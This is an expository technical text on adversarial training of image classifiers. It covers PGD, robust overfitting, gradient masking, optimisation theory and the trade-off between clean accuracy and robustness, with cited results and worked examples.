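Standard training can return a fragile network even when a robust one fits the data equally well. The obvious remedy is to change what training minimises. Adversarial training replaces each example with the worst allowed version that a search can find. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues showed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that this produces partly robust networks on photographs, and their method is still the basis of the most robust image classifiers.

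### An inner search and an outer step

The objective is the robust risk from the first section, averaged over the training set. For each batch of images, the algorithm does the following:

1. Move each image to a random point within the perturbation budget ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's values, and change every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
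3. Bring any value that has moved by more than ε back to the edge of the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their original labels, and take an ordinary step downhill.

The inner loop is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it performs gradient ascent on the loss. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 inner steps of size 2/255 and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

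After two standard steps, the three-label classifier from the first section correctly labels (1, 2) as dog. If each value can change by up to 0.2, two inner steps of size 0.1 lead from (1, 2) to (0.8, 2.2), which the classifier labels as cat. An outer step at (0.8, 2.2) corrects the label there to dog and cuts the worst-case cross-entropy from 0.82 to 0.56. A third standard step at (1, 2) would also have corrected that label, but would have cut the worst-case loss only to 0.61.

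### The exact solution for a linear classifier

With a linear classifier and two labels, no search is necessary, because the worst change lowers the score on the correct side by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss for an example with label y is therefore

ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x) + ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)))

The sum of absolute weights is inside the loss, so it acts differently from an ordinary penalty on large weights. If p is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label under the worst change, one gradient step changes weight j by

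η · p · (y·xⱼ − ε · sign(wⱼ))

Standard training has only the first term in the brackets. The second term pulls every weight towards zero with strength ε. This pull is also multiplied by p, so it weakens as the worst-case scores grow, whereas an ordinary penalty would stay at full strength.

In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, this pull moves training away from the 10,000 weak, fragile values and towards the robust classifier that uses only the strong value x₁. Each weak value has a mean of 0.03y, and the budget is 0.06. Early in training, when p is similar for all examples, the average force on a positive weak weight is proportional to 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.03, so the weight shrinks. The force on the weight for x₁ is proportional to 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84, so that weight grows.

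### The cost of the inner loop

No formula gives the inner maximum in a deep network, so it has to be searched for, and the search takes most of the computing time. Each inner step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, which is about as much work as one step of standard training. With 10 inner steps, each update takes 11 gradient evaluations instead of one, so a training run that would have taken a day takes about 11 days.

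Adversarial training of large networks also takes a lot of memory. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, tried to reduce this by updating only some of the weights. They fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and found that 5% of its weights received 67.7% of the total adversarial gradient. Setting those weights to zero after training reduced accuracy under a 20-step attack from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% reduced it only to 39.5%. Zeroing the high-gradient weights also reduced clean accuracy much more, from 85.0% to 29.8%, so these weights matter for more than robustness. Training only about 4% of the weights, chosen by the size of their gradients, made the transformer slightly more robust than adversarially training all of them. This saves memory but not time, because every update still needs the inner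 loop and a full backward pass.

### Robust accuracy from 2017 to 2026

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy under attack fell as the attacker searched harder, from 56.1% against a single step to 50.0% against 7 steps and 45.8% against 20. On their MNIST network, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3, accuracy fell from 93.2% against one run of 40 steps to 89.3% against the best of 20 runs of 100 steps. A better search could lower accuracy under attack further.

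Network size mattered more in adversarial training than in standard training. Some small MNIST networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn to classify accurately when trained on unmodified images. A boundary that keeps a whole box around each example on the correct side can be much more complicated than one that separates the examples themselves.

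Later networks are far more robust. According to *VanillaBench*, which compared the 186 adversarially trained networks on the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network had 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 93.6% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is almost 30 points above the 2017 result, and the true improvement is probably larger because AutoAttack is stronger than the 20-step attack. The CIFAR-10 entries date from 2018 to 2024, so a newer network outside the leaderboard could be more robust.

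This network combines two pieces of work. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists its design, a WideResNet-94-16, as that of the top-ranked CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues. After adversarial training, MeanSparse suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their averages. This gives an attacker less to exploit, and the network loses little because these variations carry little information.

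The leading result is unusual, as the averages in *VanillaBench* show:

| Images | Budget | Networks | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% |

Much of the progress has come from larger networks and more data, usually images produced by a generative model. Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effect of both in 2024 by training WideResNets of different sizes on large synthetic datasets. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, they found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with both network size and data but levels off near 90%. Poor synthetic images also limit the gains from extra computing power.

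The limit exists partly because some attacks within the budget produce images that fool people too, so even a change of 8/255 can apparently alter the true label of some of these small photographs. A network counted as wrong on such an image may not have made a mistake. But the best network on the leaderboard is still about 15 points below 90%, so such images cannot account for most of its errors.

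### Overfitting to the attacks

In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter described a problem called robust overfitting. Partway through adversarial training, robust accuracy starts to fall on new images while it continues to rise on the training images, so engineers often keep the weights from before the decline.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, connect this to the surrogate loss. Minimising cross-entropy makes sense because cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, up to a constant factor. But an attack that maximises it may not find an error, because the input change that raises the bound most need not cause one. Suppose one change gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and two wrong labels 0.30 each, while another gives the correct label 0.45 and the wrong ones 0.50 and 0.05. An attack that maximised cross-entropy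 would choose the first, which has the higher value (0.92 against 0.80), although only the second produces a wrong answer.

*Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* gives the attacker a separate objective. For each wrong label, the attacker looks for the change that most increases that label's score relative to the correct label's, then uses the best one. The outer step still lowers cross-entropy. In a lecture on this work, Cevher showed CIFAR-10 learning curves in which robust overfitting appeared with ordinary 10-step PGD but not with the new attack. This suggests that a poorly chosen inner objective contributes to robust overfitting. With ten classes, however, the method needs nine inner searches per image instead of one.

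Reducing the inner loop to a single step saves most of the computation, but it can eliminate the gain in robustness. The fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst change only if the loss is linear over the whole budget. Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets, networks trained this way overfitted to the single-step examples and had no robustness against PGD. With smaller budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear that the single-step method and PGD found similar examples.

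The collapse is possible because a network can lower the loss at the point where the single step lands without lowering it elsewhere in the perturbation budget. If the loss rises to a peak at ε/2 and drops again by ε, a single step jumps over the peak and lands where the loss is low. Several smaller steps would stop near the peak. Researchers call the sudden version of this failure catastrophic overfitting, and much of the work on faster adversarial training is meant to prevent it.

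### Defences that hid their gradients

A network that is robust only against a weak search is an example of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer help an attacker find them. The simplest way to produce it is to round every input value to one of a few coarse levels before the network sees it. The output then changes only when an input value crosses from one level to another, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to decide how to change the input. An attacker can often get round this by computing the gradient as if the rounding were absent.

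*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that several published defences appeared robust because of effects like this, and that their original evaluations had been inadequate. Its attacks ran until they converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the defences' developers had already tried to design attacks specifically against them.

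Adversarial training has withstood adaptive attacks better than most of its rivals. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists four other approaches: training a network to imitate another network's probabilities, reducing the detail in the input, adding randomness, and removing noise from the input. Adaptive attacks defeated most of them. The failure of such attacks to eliminate the gains from adversarial training with several inner steps is good evidence that those gains are real, but it doesn't prove it.

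### When adversarial training reduces robustness

With little data, adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy even when the inner search is exact. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* proves this for a linear task with more input values than training examples. In this task, the first input value is 6 for one label and −6 for the other, all other values are random noise, and the attacker can change only the first value.

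Suppose the attacker can move that value by 3. Adversarial training then fits the classifier to a signal of 3 instead of 6, while the noise is unchanged. Fifty examples with 1,000 values each are easy to separate using accidental patterns in the noise, so the adversarially trained classifier relies more on these patterns and less on the weakened signal. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the middle of the theorem's range gives an error under attack of about 0.003% after standard training and about 2% after adversarial training.

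The same paper found the reversal on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when an attacker could cover a 2-by-2 square of pixels, and on bird photographs when the attacker could blur the image or change the lighting. These attacks visibly remove information about the object, whereas a change within an ordinary ℓ∞ budget may have only a small component in the informative direction. With more data, adversarial training helped again. The result therefore doesn't contradict the gains on full-size datasets.

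### The gap between the attack and the worst case

Even with plenty of data, a low training loss doesn't establish robustness. PGD can stop at a local maximum, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst loss. Training can reduce that bound while another perturbation within the budget still causes a higher loss.

Mądry and colleagues tested how often this might matter by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, in almost perpendicular directions from one another, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that PGD finds losses about as high as any attack that relies on gradients can find. The experiment cannot rule out a narrow, isolated peak that none of the runs reached.

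Suppose, however, that the search did find the exact maximum. It is natural to expect that a small enough step to lower the loss at that point would also lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, determines when this is true. Let L(θ, δ) be the loss for weights θ and change δ, and let

f(θ) = max over δ in Δ of L(θ, δ)

If Δ is closed and bounded, and the gradient of L with respect to θ exists and varies continuously, then the slope of f in a direction γ is

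max over δ* of γ · ∇L(θ, δ*)

where δ* ranges over all the changes that reach the maximum. If only one change does, the gradient of f is simply the gradient of L at that change. The outer step then lowers the worst-case loss, provided it is small enough.

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger corollary, that the gradient at any inner maximum gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) gives a counterexample showing that this can fail when several changes to the input tie for the maximum. The theorem takes the largest slope over all the tied changes, and a step that lowers the loss at one of them can raise it at another, however small the learning rate.

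Cevher illustrates this with L = xδ, where x is the only weight and δ lies between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |x|. At x = 0 every δ gives a loss of 0, so an attacker may choose δ = 1. The gradient there is 1, and the step moves x to −η, where the worst-case loss is η. But x = 0 is already the minimum, so every step away from it must raise the loss. A second weight removes this objection. Let

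L = v + 2uδ

so the worst-case loss is v + 2|u|. At u = 0 and v = 1 every δ again ties, with a loss of 1. The gradient at δ = 1 is (2, 1), and a step with η = 0.1 leads to u = −0.2 and v = 0.9. The loss at δ = 1 falls to 0.5, but the loss at δ = −1 rises to 1.3. Lowering v alone would have reduced the worst-case loss to 0.9.

A near tie causes almost the same trouble as an exact tie, which may be rare at an arbitrary setting of the weights. If u is 0.01, the worst change is unique and its gradient gives a descent direction, but the step lowers the worst-case loss only if η is below about 0.013. Minimising a maximum also tends to produce ties, because training lowers the largest loss until another equals it. Cevher reports that attacks on the same image from different starting points end at clearly different changes with similar losses, much as Mądry and colleagues had found.

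Latorre and colleagues proposed combining the gradients from several attacks. Their method, as described in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), searches for the best weighted average of the gradients at a finite set of adversarial examples. In the two-weight example, averaging the gradients (2, 1) and (−2, 1) gives (0, 1), so the update correctly lowers v and leaves u unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the method made robustness rise faster early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's outputs across a batch. Ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, a result the researchers say current theory cannot explain.

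Real training also violates the other conditions of Danskin's theorem. ReLU networks aren't differentiable everywhere, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when the inner search is inexact. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that a suboptimal change can give a zero gradient, which stops training. This can happen with the loss ReLU(wδ) at w = 1. The worst change, δ = 1, gives a loss of 1 and a nonzero gradient, but a search that starts at δ = −0.5 finds a loss of 0 and a zero gradient in both δ and w.

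Mądry and colleagues acknowledged the kinks and the inexact search, and relied on experiments in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. Those experiments are still the main reason to expect the outer step to work, since the theorem explains why it often should but does not guarantee it.

### How hard min-max problems are in general

No fast algorithm can close these gaps for every smooth min-max problem, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies a function f(x, y) that one player tries to lower by choosing x and another tries to raise by choosing y. At an approximate local min-max point, neither player can gain more than a small amount by moving a short distance alone. The paper proves that such points always exist when f is smooth and the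 distance is short enough, but that finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have solutions, though the solutions seem hard to find, and it includes computing the equilibria of games.

They also proved, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that an algorithm that can only query the values and gradients of f needs exponentially many queries to solve the problem. The number is exponential in at least one of the dimension, the required precision, and the bounds on how fast f and its gradient change. By contrast, finding an approximate local minimum of a smooth function takes a number of queries proportional to the curvature bound divided by the allowed error.

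Minimisation is easier because each step lowers the loss, and the loss has a lower limit. With two players, there may be no quantity that falls steadily. If one player adjusts x to minimise f = xy while the other adjusts y to maximise it, and both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, their distance from the balanced point (0, 0) grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step, and they spiral outwards.

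The 2020 proof allowed the constraints on x to depend on y. In adversarial training they don't, because an attacker's budget is the same whatever the weights are. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard without this dependence, even when the only constraint is that each variable lies between 0 and 1. Their proof uses the distance between the players' variables to represent the values in a circuit. Any solution of the min-max problem either gives consistent values for the circuit or solves another hard problem built into the function.

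These theorems cover arbitrary smooth functions, and their hard cases are artificial. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for many problems that are concave in y, even if they aren't convex in x. The linear classifier is easier still, because its worst-case loss is a convex function of the weights.

The theorems also concern a balance between two players, while adversarial training only needs a low worst-case loss. Suppose one player chooses x to minimise (x − y)² and the other chooses y to maximise it, with both numbers between 0 and 1. No balanced point exists, because the first player lowers the loss by matching the second, and the second then raises it by moving away. But x = ½ still has the lowest worst-case loss, ¼. The hardness of finding a balance therefore doesn't prove that lowering the robust risk is equally hard. Lowering it is at least as hard as standard training, which is the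 special case with a perturbation budget of zero, so the NP-hardness results for standard training carry over.

### Large steps in the linear case

For linear classifiers, the inner maximum can be computed exactly, and researchers can prove where training ends up. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) assume that some linear classifier labels every training example correctly under all changes within an ℓ∞ budget. The allowed versions of each example form a box. They prove that, for any constant step size, gradient descent on the worst-case logistic loss converges in direction to the robust max-margin classifier, which separates these boxes with the largest ℓ2 margin. An earlier proof needed a step size of order e^(−√d), where d is the number of input values. This is around 10⁻²⁴ for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values.

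On their two-point dataset, adversarial training makes the implicit bias of gradient descent more favourable to robustness. Both points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), have label +1, and the perturbation budget is 0.25. Under standard training the weight vector converges to the direction (2, 1), which gives a classifier that withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.42 on both points. Under adversarial training it converges to the direction (1, 0), and the classifier withstands changes of up to 0.5.

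But convergence is extremely slow. On these two points, the distance from the final direction eventually shrinks in proportion to (ln ln t)/(ln t), where t is the number of steps. If the distance equalled this ratio, it would be 0.19 after a million steps and 0.15 after a billion.

The loss can also behave worse than in standard training. A small version of the construction in the paper has one example with label +1, a first value of 2 and 100 further values of 0.1. The budget is 0.5, the step size is 1, and all the weights start at zero:

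| Steps | Loss in standard training | Worst-case loss in adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 9.04 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 10.89 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.0006 |

The best robust classifier ignores the 100 small values, because an attacker can reverse their signs. But their weights don't settle easily at zero. The pull on a positive weight is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the pull on a negative weight is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Neither pull weakens as the weight approaches zero, so the weights overshoot. All 100 move together, so the loss jumps. The weights land close to zero by chance at the fourth step, but they overshoot again later, and the loss rises again at the ninth step.

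Feng and Paudice prove that on some data such rises in the loss happen infinitely often. In standard logistic regression on separable data, large steps can make the loss rise and fall at first, but it eventually stops rising. They also prove that no single rate of convergence holds for all datasets. For a budget c below 2 and any number of steps T above 64/c, there is a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a positive constant that depends only on c, whatever the constant step size. Large steps overshoot, and very small steps barely move the weights in that time.

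The dataset changes with T, so this doesn't mean that training fails on any particular one. On each fixed dataset, the loss eventually shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. The bad datasets also need an enormous number of input values. With c = 1 and T = 65, the single example has about 286 million, nearly all of them equal to 1/16,900. The theorem rules out a guarantee of training speed that holds for every dataset, but we can infer little from it about ordinary images.

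For deep networks, Feng and Paudice report experiments rather than convergence proofs. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and the squared loss. In standard training, sharpness usually rose to about 2/η and hovered there, as in earlier work. In adversarial training, sharpness rose at first, then oscillated and drifted downwards over longer periods. The pattern held for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

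One possible explanation was that the training data now changed at every step. To test this, the researchers trained a network on images with small random changes instead of attacks, and the sharpness behaved as it does in standard training. The decline in sharpness therefore seems to depend on choosing changes that raise the loss.

They found a similar effect in a network with two weights, x and y, whose output is (x + δ)y and whose target is 0. Without an attacker, every point with x = 0 or y = 0 is a minimum, and training from suitable starts ends with x = 0 and a sharpness just below 2/η, where η is the step size. If an attacker can choose δ between −c and c, x = 0 no longer guarantees an output of 0, so only points with y = 0 are minima. The sharpness at these points is (|x| + c)². With small steps, and under a mild condition on the path, training ends at a point where the sharpness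 is of order η + c², far below 2/η. The deep-network experiments computed sharpness with the adversarial examples held fixed, so those measurements leave out how the attacks change with the weights.

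## Must robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unmodified images than ordinary networks do. This drop in accuracy may be unavoidable if no classifier can be both accurate and robust on the data. It may instead come from too little training data, too small a network or a poor training method, in which case better engineering could remove it.

### The measured cost

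*VanillaBench* measures the loss in clean accuracy for the adversarially trained networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. The fairest reference is an ordinary network of the same design. For 94 of the 184 networks with a match, however, no ordinary network of exactly that design has a published accuracy, so the comparison uses a related design. The table gives average losses in percentage points:

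| Images and budget | Average clean accuracy | Loss against matched designs | Loss, exact matches only | Loss against the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |

The last column overstates the effect of adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the best ordinary network reaches 96.1% accuracy, while an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a typical matched design, reaches 80.8%. Adversarial training cannot have caused this 15-point gap, because neither network was trained that way.

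The matched figures may instead understate the accuracy lost to robustness. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks under ℓ∞ budgets used extra training data, which probably raised their clean accuracy. The ImageNet references come from each design's original training recipe, and better recipes now exist. A few robust networks beat their matched reference by at most 0.4 points, but on CIFAR-10 this happens only where the match is approximate, and on ImageNet the reference comes from an original recipe.

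More robust networks on the leaderboard are not generally less accurate. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under the ℓ∞ budget average 93.7% clean accuracy, six points above the average for all 98. Larger networks and more data have improved both robustness and clean accuracy, though each network still has lower clean accuracy than its counterpart trained in the standard way.

### Distances between image classes

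A conflict is unavoidable if an attacker can turn two inputs with different labels into the same input, because no classifier can then be right about both. This can happen only when the two inputs are at most 2ε apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four image collections for such pairs, using the ℓ∞ distance:

| Images | Twice the usual budget (2ε) | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels |
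|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |

Once a few duplicated or very noisy images are excluded, every distance between images with different labels is more than twice the perturbation budget. Tsipras and colleagues describe a task in which accuracy and robustness provably conflict, but it lacks this separation because the inputs for its two labels overlap.

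Yang and colleagues then proved that separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose inputs with different labels are always at least 2r apart, and the classifier chooses the label of the nearest possible input. After a change shorter than r, an input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays correct. If the CIFAR-10 distances held for all possible images, r would be 0.106, over three times the largest change usually allowed.

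The proof requires the complete set of possible images for each label, but the table covers only finite collections. Yang and colleagues accept this limit, but argue that close pairs must be rare if none appear in the test sets. Separation is also easy to achieve under the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest difference at any single value, because two unrelated photographs nearly always differ strongly somewhere, whatever their labels. The measurement therefore removes one reason to think a loss of accuracy is inevitable, but it doesn't show whether a network can represent or learn the robust classifier.

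### Robust classifiers may have to be more complicated

The kind of classifier used can also create a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gives an example in which every input value is +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time. With 40,000 values, their sum averages +800 when the label is +1 and −800 when it is −1, with a standard deviation of 200. A classifier that predicts the sign of the sum is therefore right 99.997% of the time.

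An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can move the sum by 20,000 and defeat this classifier. But rounding each value to the nearer of −1 and +1 before adding undoes every change smaller than 1. With rounding, the classifier is exactly as accurate under this attack as on clean inputs.

A linear classifier can't round. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier has a substantial error rate under attack on this task, however many values the input has. For classifiers that simply add up some selection of the values,

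robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

where γ is a positive constant that depends only on the budget. As the clean error of such a classifier approaches zero, its robust error approaches 100%. Someone who tried only these classifiers would find a strict trade-off and might blame the data, although a slightly more complicated classifier avoids it.

A classifier can't safely round the values in a photograph, and for some tasks any repair requires a lot of computation. In Nakkiran's second example, the input contains a faint copy of the label and a string of bits that determine the label through a very hard computation. An ordinary classifier reads the copy, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to carry out the computation, which takes exponential time. Nakkiran doubts that such tasks occur in nature, but notes that accuracy and robustness would still conflict if the computation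 were merely too hard for the networks that people currently train.

### How far the boundary has to move

At the other extreme, a classifier may divide the input space in any way at all. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compared two such unrestricted classifiers for data with two labels: the one with the lowest ordinary error and the one with the lowest robust error. Within any bounded part of the input space, they proved that no point in one classifier's region for a label is farther than

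C√ε

from the other classifier's region for that label. Here C does not depend on the budget ε. This bound holds even if the most accurate boundary has corners. If the boundary is smooth, the distance is at most of order ε.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the classifier with the lowest robust error gives label 1 to a point that lies a distance D outside the best region for label 1. Relabelling a ball of radius about D/2 around that point as 0 removes errors at a rate proportional to D, because label 0 is more common there. It also creates a new edge where an attacker can cause errors, at a rate proportional to ε/D. If D is much larger than √ε, the relabelling removes more errors than it adds, so the original classifier did not have the lowest robust error. Along a smooth boundary, the ball can keep a fixed radius as D shrinks. The rate of added errors is then proportional to ε, so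 D can be at most of order ε.

These bounds limit the distance D by which the boundary is misplaced, rather than the accuracy lost. The theorem assumes that one label becomes steadily more common as you move away from the boundary, so the labels are almost equally likely close to it. Misplacing the boundary by D therefore adds only about D² to the error, or order ε² in the smooth case. An unrestricted classifier should lose very little clean accuracy when the perturbation budget is small.

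To learn such a classifier from examples, the finite-sample version of the theorem needs enough of them to fill the input space densely. Morris and colleagues show that a number of order ε^(−3d/2) is enough in d dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms. For ε = 0.1 and ten dimensions, that is about 10¹⁵ examples, or at least 10²⁰ for the sharper bound on smooth boundaries. For the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the smaller requirement is about 10⁴⁶⁰⁸. They expect that a better proof could lower these numbers, but even their most optimistic estimate, of order ε^(−d), grows exponentially with the dimension.

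### A cost that unlimited data does not remove

When the classes overlap, a fixed perturbation budget can reduce clean accuracy no matter how much data there is. Kumano (2026) proved this in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* for in-context learning, in which a model with fixed weights learns a new task from labelled examples in its prompt. In the proof, the inputs for each of the two labels follow a Gaussian distribution, and the two distributions have opposite means.

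To classify clean inputs as accurately as possible, the model should weight each input value by its mean divided by its variance. Against an attacker with an ℓ2 budget, the best weight is

mean / (variance + τ)

where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. Suppose the first value has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.3 and variance 0.01. With a budget of 0.58, τ is 1:

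| Goal | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 1 and 30 | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| Robust accuracy | 0.50 and 0.30 | 88.0% | 69.2% |

The second value is faint but very reliable, so the clean classifier depends on it almost completely. The robust classifier has to give up most of that information because an attacker can reverse it.

Kumano proved that an adversarially trained transformer with enough layers learns the robust weights but loses clean accuracy, even with infinitely many training tasks and prompt examples. The loss disappears only if there is no attacker or if all the informative directions have the same variance. In the second case, adding τ shrinks every weight by the same factor, which leaves the answers unchanged.

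This agrees with the other theorems. The Gaussian inputs overlap, so Yang and colleagues' separation argument does not apply. τ also goes to zero as the budget does, as the boundary theorem would suggest.

The proof covers transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention. Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention and tested whether they could tell apart pairs of image classes not seen in training. On Tiny-ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, another photograph collection, it raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. The drop in clean accuracy on Caltech-256 is about as large as the variation between runs, so it may be partly due to chance.

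### How much more data robustness needs

Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, finding it may take more examples than finding one that is only accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for a simple case with two labels. The inputs for each label follow a Gaussian distribution, and the two means are negatives of each other.

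For example, suppose an input has 10,000 values, each with a mean of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can use a single labelled example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise nearly cancels across 10,000 values, so the classifier is over 99.9% accurate on clean inputs.

Under attack, the noise in the weights adds up instead of cancelling, because an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget gains from the absolute size of every weight, whatever its sign. With a budget of 0.5, this classifier's robust accuracy is practically zero. Averaging more examples shrinks the noise, and robust accuracy rises to about 57% with five examples and 99.6% with ten.

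Averaging needs on the order of ε²√d examples for robust accuracy, where d is the number of input values, but only one example for clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that every learning algorithm needs at least on the order of ε²√d/log d examples for robust accuracy, so none can do much better than averaging. Kumano found the same gap for in-context learners, which need one example in the prompt for clean predictions and on the order of √d for robust ones.

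How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the data. In a second task, whose input values are all +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust, but rounding the input first reduces the number back to one. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. This may be why researchers achieved robustness on MNIST much earlier than on photographs.

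On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks fail mainly on new images. Yang and colleagues trained one that reached about 93% accuracy under attack on its training images but only 43.5% on test images. Without an attack, its accuracy was 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on test images. The network was both accurate and robust on the training set, so the two goals did not conflict, at least on those images.

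The need for data can far exceed √d. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed tasks on which an accurate classifier is trivial to learn and a perfectly robust one exists, but no algorithm can learn the robust one from a realistic number of examples. For 50,000 examples, their construction needs only 23 input values. The first 22 are random signs, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of their 4.2 million combinations. The last value is a tiny copy of the label, which an attacker can set to zero. A robust classifier therefore has to implement the rule, but the training examples reveal it for at most 1.2% of the combinations. Averaged over all possible rules, a learned classifier does no better than chance on the rest, so its average robust accuracy is below 51%.

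Real images are unlikely to follow arbitrary rules, but Prach and Lampert found a weaker version of the pattern in CIFAR-10. They used principal component analysis, which sorts directions in the input space by how much the images vary along them. The first 512 directions contain about 98% of the variation. A standard network given only the remaining 2% still classified about 85% of test images correctly. The first 16 directions contain 72% of the variation, yet a network given only those classified about 43% of test images correctly, despite fitting over 99% of its training images. The directions with little variation carry information that transfers easily to new images, but small changes to an image can overwrite it.

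They also trained networks whose outputs cannot change quickly, which makes robustness provable, on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. Extra computing time without extra data helped much less. Their best network trained on the full training set reached about 62%. If the trend continued, reaching 92% would take six more doublings, to 3.2 million images. It would probably take more, since each doubling would add less as accuracy gets high.

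### Network size and computation

Robustness may also require larger networks. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered networks that fit n examples with d input values each, where the labels contain some noise. About n weights can be enough to fit the examples, but a smooth fit, in which the output changes slowly between them, needs about n · d. With p weights of limited size, the steepest slope of the function is at least of order

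√(nd/p)

For CIFAR-10, n · d is about 154 million, 14 times the number of weights in a ResNet-18. Ignoring constants, a ResNet-18 that fitted noisy labels this closely would need a maximum slope nearly four times that of a network with 154 million weights. The theorem assumes inputs that spread out in all d dimensions, but photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values, so the real requirement could be much lower. The theorem also gives only a lower bound on the slope, so even a large network may not fit the data smoothly.

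The slow-changing networks that Prach and Lampert tested do not seem to be limited mainly by their size. They fitted the CIFAR-10 training images robustly, in one case almost perfectly even for ℓ2 changes of length 1, but did much worse on test images. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to become necessary once there is much more data to fit.

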